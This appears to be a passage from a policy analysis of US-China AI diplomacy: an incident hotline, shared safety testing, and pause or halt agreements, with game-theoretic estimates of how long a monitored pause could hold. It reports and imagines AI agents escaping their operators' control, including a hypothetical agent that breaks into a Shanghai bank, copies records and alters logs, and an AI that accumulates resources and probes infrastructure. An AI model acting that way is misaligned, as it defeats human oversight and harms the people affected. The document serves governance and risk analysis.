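A harm-based trigger would not have alerted Beijing to either of the summer's break-ins, though they were the best available warning that something similar could happen in China. The broadest trigger might produce so many alerts that nobody reads them.

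*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) suggests a useful comparison, because governments already have a rule for reporting outbreaks. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report an event that meets any two of four tests: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may disrupt travel or trade. The tests for an AI incident could be whether an agent escaped its operators' control, reached another country, did serious damage or looked like a deliberate attack. The Australian breach would qualify because the agent escaped its operators' control and reached another country.

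### Who would answer

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It grew out of trade talks, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, was involved in early discussions about setting it up, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. If the finance ministries run it, they will have good bank contacts but few people who can judge why an AI agent misbehaved. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

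The two governments already have other lines, including the defence telephone link they agreed on in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline from 2016. War on the Rocks finds that such mechanisms have generally not worked as Washington expected when tensions were high, and the unanswered call of 2023 is one example. CBS News reported that in September the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident that began at a company and spread to a military network could therefore go unhandled unless each side decides beforehand which line takes over.

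*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The Carnegie Endowment, which published Singer's case for talks, has also published a hotline proposal by Lucy Luo, who wants the line to correct the shortcomings of earlier crisis communications and meet the demands of frontier AI. The record of US-China lines is therefore a better starting point than the 1963 Moscow hotline. An AI line would work better than the existing ones if engineers on both ends had standing permission to exchange basic technical facts without consulting their leaders, and if each side had to acknowledge every message.

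A hotline could also help with dangers that neither country caused. Lawfare describes a hypothetical AI from a third country's laboratory that accumulates resources on stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing would have only minutes to act together.

These agreements won't work if governments learn about accidents from the news. Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed federal safety standards, independent audits, reporting of serious failures and a secure hotline to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The reporting rule may matter more than the hotline, since American officials cannot warn China about an accident that a company has kept to itself.

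### A break-in at a Shanghai bank

Suppose an AI agent that an American laboratory is testing escapes its test environment and breaks into a bank in Shanghai, where it copies customer records and alters the logs. Within two hours, the bank's engineers trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States and call the authorities. Chinese officials think the cause could be criminals, American intelligence or an accident. Nobody in the US government knows about the break-in, and the laboratory knows that an agent has escaped but not where it went.

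If Beijing calls first, an American official's denial that anyone ordered the break-in proves little, even if it is true, because an official covering up espionage would say the same thing. A warning sent before the bank notices anything is much more persuasive, because a spy agency would ruin its own operation by sending one.

Suppose Beijing initially considers an accident and an ordered attack equally likely, and expects Washington to send a timely warning after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of ordered attacks. Beijing should then raise the probability of an accident to about 92 percent if it receives a warning and lower it to about 30 percent if it doesn't. The channel could therefore make things worse if Beijing overestimated how quickly American laboratories notice and report accidents. If Beijing expected timely warnings after only 20 percent of accidents, silence would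 lower the probability only to about 46 percent.

Once the two sides are talking, the Americans could say when the test began, which servers the agent used and who else it had attacked. American victims would be especially good evidence of an accident. Shutting the agent down would help the bank but would not settle who was responsible, since a government that had ordered the attack could also stop it. The bank might have to share records that expose its weaknesses, and the laboratory might have to reveal something about an unreleased model. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

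A phone line between the two governments doesn't help if machines respond before officials can use it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He wants protections for critical infrastructure, including finance. Sisson, a participant in the same US-China expert dialogue, proposes that only humans be allowed to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments also promised that no AI would retaliate on its own, Chinese officials would have time to call Washington.

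A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate operation as an accident. It would have less reason to do so if the country the agent came from had to help repair the damage whatever the cause, and the excuse would become less believable each time it was used.

The case is harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model. Suppose an unknown group downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a bank in New York. The Chinese developer could not shut the model down, and Beijing might know no more about the attacker than Washington.

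### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

The US and Chinese governments already wanted to keep powerful AI from terrorists and criminals before the current talks. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. They could cooperate fairly easily on preventing the theft of closed models, because a thief who sold either country's model could endanger both. Singer adds that some of the most useful protections against misuse have little to do with AI companies, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, which is needed worldwide.

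The two governments' interests diverge over open-source models, which anyone can download. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the governments were considering talks, and according to Digital Watch, the likely subjects included misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors. A company that has released a model's parameters cannot refuse dangerous requests or ban the people who make them, as the operator of a closed model can, and users can often remove the model's safeguards.

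Chinese developers have a safety argument for openness as well as a commercial interest in it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the company Zhipu argued in a paper on one of its early models that wide access to language models is a defence against their harms and an alternative to restricting them. This argument is reasonable for software, because a model that can help a hacker find a flaw can also help an engineer fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

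The two governments could therefore treat these risks differently, encouraging developers to use new models to repair widely used software, but requiring them to test whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons before releasing its parameters. If a model failed, its developer would have to keep it closed or remove dangerous material from the training data and try again. China would keep most of its open-weight strategy. It would probably accept such a rule only if American open-weight developers faced the same test and Chinese testers could run the test themselves.

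### Sharing tests without sharing secrets

Singer thinks the two governments should begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars, although developers keep changing their models after release and users keep discovering new abilities. Tests in both countries are still immature, and few follow a common standard. The two governments could usefully compare how to organize a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem first.

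He would withhold the methods testers use to get models to disclose sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make an attack easier. Another reason to withhold the actual questions is that a developer can train a model on them and get a good score without making the model safer. American testers could instead share the structure of a test, the scoring rules and a few harmless examples, and Chinese testers could build their own version. The two sides would learn less than from a common test, but neither would have to trust the other with dangerous material.

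The Center for American Progress wants both governments to commit to publishing the latest research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that this research gives no lasting competitive advantage. It also argues that the United States might gain by publishing some of it even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use it to make their open-weight models safer. The claim about competitive advantage is doubtful, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and companies may be reluctant to give it away. The argument for publishing even if China does not is stronger, at least for methods that only detect dangerous behavior.

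Beijing may be open to something more ambitious than an exchange of methods. The Yuyuantantian post that set out conditions for the dialogue in August also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. American officials could find out what this means by proposing one harmless trial in which engineers from both countries test the same public model and compare results. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system.

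### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel's poll of seven former American officials and six Track 2 or AI safety experts is the most direct attempt to find out which of these subjects might produce agreement in a real negotiation. Both groups rated each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on how likely a government dialogue was to make meaningful progress on it and how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

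Among the former officials, only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software passed 50 percent on feasibility. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

- AI that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

He recommends a working group on the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

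With so few people, one changed answer can alter the result. If the middle of the scale stands for 50 percent, a subject that averaged 3.14 among the seven officials would be just above 50 percent, but one official changing a 4 to a 2 would lower the average to 2.86. Kimmel recruited through personal contacts, so nobody can calculate how far these views differ from those of other experts. Kimmel asked some experienced Americans what they expect of Beijing, but did not ask Chinese officials what they would agree to.

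### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in what governments and companies had written. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject and discussed where their judgments differed.

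| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, unexplained decisions | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, risk assessments, liability, limits on data or compute |

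These results support talks about testing, but they also show how different the tests were. The tests in American documents were about whether AI made it easier to build a weapon than the internet already did. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for content on hazardous chemicals, which it put in the same forbidden category as gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. The weak agreement on disclosure is a bad sign for the incident channel, which depends on companies telling officials what went wrong.

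The comparison also draws on different kinds of sources for each country. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded, while nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. A phrase that appears in both a Tencent report and a White House order does not show that the two governments would agree to it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the areas of common ground may not be those where dialogue is most valuable, and their strongest matches, on reliability and information for users, concern ordinary product safety.

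The study and Kimmel's poll both support talks on dangerous capabilities and non-state actors, but they are not independent, because Kimmel took some of his twelve subjects from the study.

### What "secure and controllable" means

In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that when American and Chinese officials use such words, one side may mean protecting users while the other means protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. Translation adds to the problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

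Beijing also worries about threats to the party's rule, so a shared promise to prevent "AI safety incidents" could cause a quarrel the first time either government invoked it. If an American chatbot helped Chinese users organize a protest, Beijing might report an incident and ask Washington to make the company stop. American officials would see the request as a demand for censorship and might begin to ignore the channel.

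Negotiators can avoid much of this by listing events instead of defining safety. Engineers in both countries would recognize an agent entering a computer system without permission, a developer losing control of a model, or a thief copying a model's parameters. The list would leave out Beijing's concern about political content and Washington's concern about distillation, which each government would have to pursue elsewhere.

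## Agreements to slow or halt frontier development

An agreement on the pace of AI development would require far more of both governments than incident warnings or shared tests, because it would limit what their laboratories may build. Pacing slows development, a pause stops it for a set time, and a halt stops it with no fixed end date. Proposals range from non-binding talks about pacing to a halt that could last for decades.

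### The open letter and the pacing talks

The latest push for a slowdown came from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for leading labs around the world to slow down or pause together. Its cofounder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wanted labs to be able to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A commentary from Fudan University stresses that the proposed pause depended on labs in several countries stopping together.

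In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this distinction helped attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By early August it had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026).

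The signatories were senior, but by one early count they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the danger. In September, Pachocki wrote more bluntly that no lab had solved alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

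In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident the others would follow. The 2026 signatories instead asked for help with that problem.

The Center for American Progress turned the letter into an agenda for the September talks. It wanted five results:

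- a hotline for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a threat serious enough to require pacing
- a working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country uses tests and restrictions to slow releases
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and possible pacing

The September summit produced the hotline, in the form of the incident channel, but apparently no agreed definition and no talks about pacing.

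Washington would give up little under this agenda beyond some safety research and the details of an embarrassing accident. It would learn whether Bessent is right that China would refuse to pause. Beijing would have to spend less of the meeting on export controls, but it would hear how Washington plans to stop an American lab from rushing out a dangerous model. Both governments could easily be better off holding these talks, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept an actual limit.

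### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan takes the form of a story in which the US government makes wise choices and every other government pursues its own interests. Its timetable is:

| Date | What happens |
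|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and bring their chips under joint monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2035 | Both countries pause at about the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts, and superintelligence follows |

In the same scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). During the pause, millions or billions of copies of expert-level AI would work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

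Existing companies could keep training and selling models, but they would have to reveal their research methods. Each government would send auditors into the other's data centres and chip factories. The United States would give up its lead and its companies' technical secrets. In return, it would get good evidence that China was not racing ahead and more time to make superintelligence safe. China would give up most of its chance of running a secret program, but *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would gain an enforced tie in a race it is losing. It would also get access to the models that companies in both countries trained under the ceiling.

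Washington therefore makes the larger concession, and the story assumes that it agrees. A reader who commented on the announcement thought this was the main gap. The reader wrote that politicians do not usually see AI policy as part of a race to superintelligence with China, and that a government that did would probably take over the AI companies. The first point fairly describes Washington today. A takeover would not rule out a deal, since a government might find it easier to restrain labs that it owned.

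### A halt to work on superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go furthest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues want both limits because better algorithms would let models keep improving under a limit on compute alone. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

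The ceiling on training computation that Scher and colleagues propose is below the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the ceiling would allow. Companies could still run their existing models and develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but they could not train more powerful general models. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. They would encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the two countries stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

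Both countries would give up any benefits a stronger general model might have brought. The United States would probably give up more. Scher and colleagues accept that it would cede its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. China would have to stop trying to catch up, and it would have to let inspectors monitor its chips. In return, it would gain an equal place on the council and an end to a race in which it is behind.

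Both governments would benefit mainly from a lower risk of catastrophe, so the draft appeals only to a government that takes that risk very seriously. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They acknowledge that when they wrote the draft, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they propose reaching one in stages, starting with transparency measures.

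### How long a pause could hold

Gan's model of a monitored pause offers a way to estimate how long such an agreement might last. It starts with a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has less to absorb as it gets closer. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates and used them to calculate that absorbing the leader's ideas accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, so all three figures are estimates rather than measurements.

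Suppose both countries stop improving their models during a pause but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat late in the pause has more compute than one that cheats at the beginning, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. Catching up would take 12 months if the cheating began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader is as far ahead as before but has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

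Inspectors have to find a secret program within that time. Let *w* be the number of months they have and *m* the average number of discoveries they would make per month if a secret program existed. Their chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). It has to reach the 32 percent that deters cheating in Gan's example, which means that

*m* × *w* ≥ 0.383

At the start of the pause, the monthly detection rate, *m*, has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret program. After two years, *m* has to be 0.067, which requires roughly twice as much monitoring.

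Both countries also have to think the pause is worth the monitoring. In the example, each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.0556 (1.5 divided by 27). At that level of monitoring, inspectors need at least 6.9 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would outweigh the gain from the pause, and both countries would rather race.

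Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Shortest response time the pause can tolerate | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
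| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. If monitoring cost half as much, the proposed three-year pause could last almost to its end. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

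The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. They also assume that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, however much compute the leader had. If the leader's breakout also got faster, the original pause could last only until month 12.4. Even when a pause can hold, both sides racing is still an equilibrium.

In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself. With Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that beats human experts in every field. A breakout would then be worth attempting only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to launch a cyberattack.

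The general warning is more reliable than the dates. A pause becomes harder to protect each month if chips keep accumulating. Negotiators could slow this by limiting the growth of compute as well as the training of new models. Plan A instead lets compute grow, so that secret projects stay small by comparison.

In this model, Plan A would also make a pause harder to sustain because it would make the two countries more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. No pause could hold between them at Gan's original monitoring cost, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. Chinese leaders are more likely to accept equal terms, but both countries would need more monitoring under those terms. By 2035, when a five-year pause is planned to start, monitoring would have to be far cheaper or faster than in Gan's example.

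### Would China see a trap?

Beijing has already objected to slowing AI development in ways that would keep China in second place. Plan A largely avoids this problem by setting the same limit for both countries, and Scher and colleagues would give them equal standing on the council.

Export controls would be a good test of American intentions. Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the chip supply. Scher and colleagues propose aiming export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement. Either proposal would be a major change from current American policy.

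Unequal prospects also make a follower more likely to cheat. In Gan's original example, each country expects half the control over AI if they race. If the leader instead expects 60 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating, while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. The pause then fails after 2.9 months. The United States might therefore have to offer China something extra, such as access to American models, to make the deal last.

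China would also worry about hidden American chips. The United States has more compute, so if both countries hid the same percentage of their chips, the American secret program would be larger. A rule that each side must account for 98.5 percent of its chips would therefore favor the United States, and negotiators might do better to limit the absolute number that each side could leave unaccounted for.

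### Would the United States give up its lead?

A common ceiling would eventually remove the lead that Bessent wants American labs to keep, but a joint pause that froze each country at its own level would preserve it. The lead also lets the United States slow down for a while without a deal. In Gan's simulations, racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, used for safety research, would cut that to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length would cut it to 27 percent. China's agreement matters more after that, because a leader that had paused alone would have lost its lead by then, whereas a joint pause could continue. Extending the joint pause to 24 months would cut the risk to 7 percent.

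These results support acting early, but they rest on the optimistic assumption that the danger from both programs ends once either country safely reaches the final stage. If each program stays dangerous until it reaches that stage itself, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk. Most of the benefit would then depend on better safety work in the follower's labs, which could be required by an agreement but not by an American slowdown.

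AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could make American companies slow down today with very little preparation. That may be true legally and technically, but a unilateral slowdown would be harder politically than a joint pause, because the administration would have to defend letting China narrow the US lead while getting nothing in return.

### The benefits that would wait

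A slowdown would also delay new medicines, cheaper services and scientific discoveries. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which criticized Anthropic's June proposal, noted that humanity had survived the three years since the 2023 letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. This is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the risks of automated AI research, which had hardly begun in 2023.

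Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Under Plan A's slowdown, economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year", according to Rodriguez and Cox, because companies could make full use of AI as capable as human experts. *Introducing Plan A* includes a cure for cancer by 2035. If AI is anywhere near that powerful, a decade of caution would still bring enormous benefits. A delay would forgo less if AI is weaker, but there would also be less danger to justify it.

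A government could recover some of the benefits lost during a pause by redirecting companies' chips. The Institute for Progress suggests that when automated research becomes too risky, companies should move compute and staff to new applications or to safety. People would then get more use out of existing models while they waited for better ones. This would work well for a pause of a year or two. Over a halt lasting decades, people would eventually exhaust most of what existing models can offer, and some would die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

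Delay has other dangers. *Introducing Plan A* lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the risks that AI might help reduce, and argues that these risks accumulate during a delay. On that view, the best length for a pause depends on how quickly safety research progresses, and a pause in which researchers learned little would be hard to defend.

### If a pause failed

A pause that collapsed could lead to a faster race than the one it replaced. Both countries would have more chips, and their labs would restart at the same time, after trust between the two countries had broken down. In Gan's model, compute doubles four times during a two-year pause, so the countries would resume with 16 times the compute they had at the start.

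Plan A tries to prevent this by making chips easy to destroy. In the story, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, within the other's reach. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips to stop the other from seizing them. This arrangement could reduce the AI safety risks of a collapse but increase other dangers, because a government might hesitate to destroy such valuable chips and its rival might attack first in the hope of capturing them.

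The world could instead dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. They reject this approach as politically harder, since it would also take away safe uses of AI. It would make any hidden stock of chips more valuable, because a secret project would face less competition from legal ones.

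Sharing research could also undermine an agreement. In an online debate about Plan A, one critic wanted to restrict the publication of advanced AI research while American and Chinese officials worked inside each other's labs. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn any very efficient new method and could use it in secret, which might end the agreement. Under Plan A, research would be public, so everyone else could learn such methods too. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe.

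Safety methods discovered during a pause would still work after it collapsed, if labs kept using them. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later danger by almost two-thirds. A failed pause could therefore leave the world safer than an uninterrupted race, but only if the research had produced real progress and the extra chips did not cancel it out.

### How an agreement would end

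A government is unlikely to accept a limit on AI development unless it knows how it could get out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none says what it would have to achieve in order to end for all its members. Most explain only how one country can leave. An AI agreement would also need to say when its limits could be relaxed, since nearly everyone who proposes a limit expects that to happen one day.

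Finke compares several ways to decide when to end a halt. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could prepare for it by stockpiling chips and ideas, and AI might still be unsafe on that date. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not let outsiders make such an important decision. The panel could have a narrower task, such as deciding whether researchers had solved a set list of safety problems. Scher and colleagues would want several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

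Finke recommends that the agreement start with a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Governments would then raise the limit gradually as developers met those conditions. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

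Four months' notice may be too short for an agreement between the United States and China, because both already have large data centres and would not need to build new ones. After two years of Gan's pause, the trailing country could catch up in less than six months. If it secretly began training when it gave notice, it would have mostly caught up by the time it was free to leave. Inspectors would therefore need to stay throughout the notice period, when the departing country would have the least reason to welcome them.

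The two governments would also have to decide what happens if they disagree about whether AI has become safe. If the limit stayed in place until both agreed to lift it, either could prevent a restart, and the country ahead in AI might fear that its rival would never agree. Either could end the limit by doing nothing if it expired unless both renewed it. A limit that rose slowly by default might suit both better. Either government could object to an increase, but only with evidence of a specific danger, and could delay it only once or twice.

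### What both governments would have to believe

For a deal, Washington and Beijing would both have to think a race was dangerous, but in Gan's model a higher perceived risk does not always make one easier to reach. If a race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, a pause is barely possible at the original monitoring cost. At 40 percent, the figure in the main example, it can last almost 19 months. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart development would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the pause could then last only until month 10.4.

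Both governments would have to believe that more time would reduce the danger. A government that expected little progress in alignment research would think a pause only postponed the same risk, unless it was prepared to accept a halt lasting decades.

The United States and China would agree to halt frontier development only if neither were too confident of winning. An American president who expected a few more months of work to bring a decisive and safe victory would refuse to stop, and so would a Chinese leader who expected to overtake the United States soon.

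Finally, both sides would have to find the monitoring affordable and reliable, and believe the other would respond in time if it found a violation. Finding a secret data centre in month five would be of little use if the president then spent three months debating what the evidence meant.

Neither government appears to hold all these beliefs now. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. But Trump had called such fears a hoax, and many Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is a long way off.

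A conditional agreement might suit the United States and China even if they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. The Institute for Progress proposes defining which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and slowing them only if they cross agreed thresholds. A government that thinks those thresholds are far away would give up little by signing, while a more worried government would gain some protection. When a lab reached a threshold, the leading country would be closest to a decisive advantage and so have the most reason to break its promise. The two governments would therefore need to have inspectors and monitoring equipment in place well before then, while the rule still barely restricted them.
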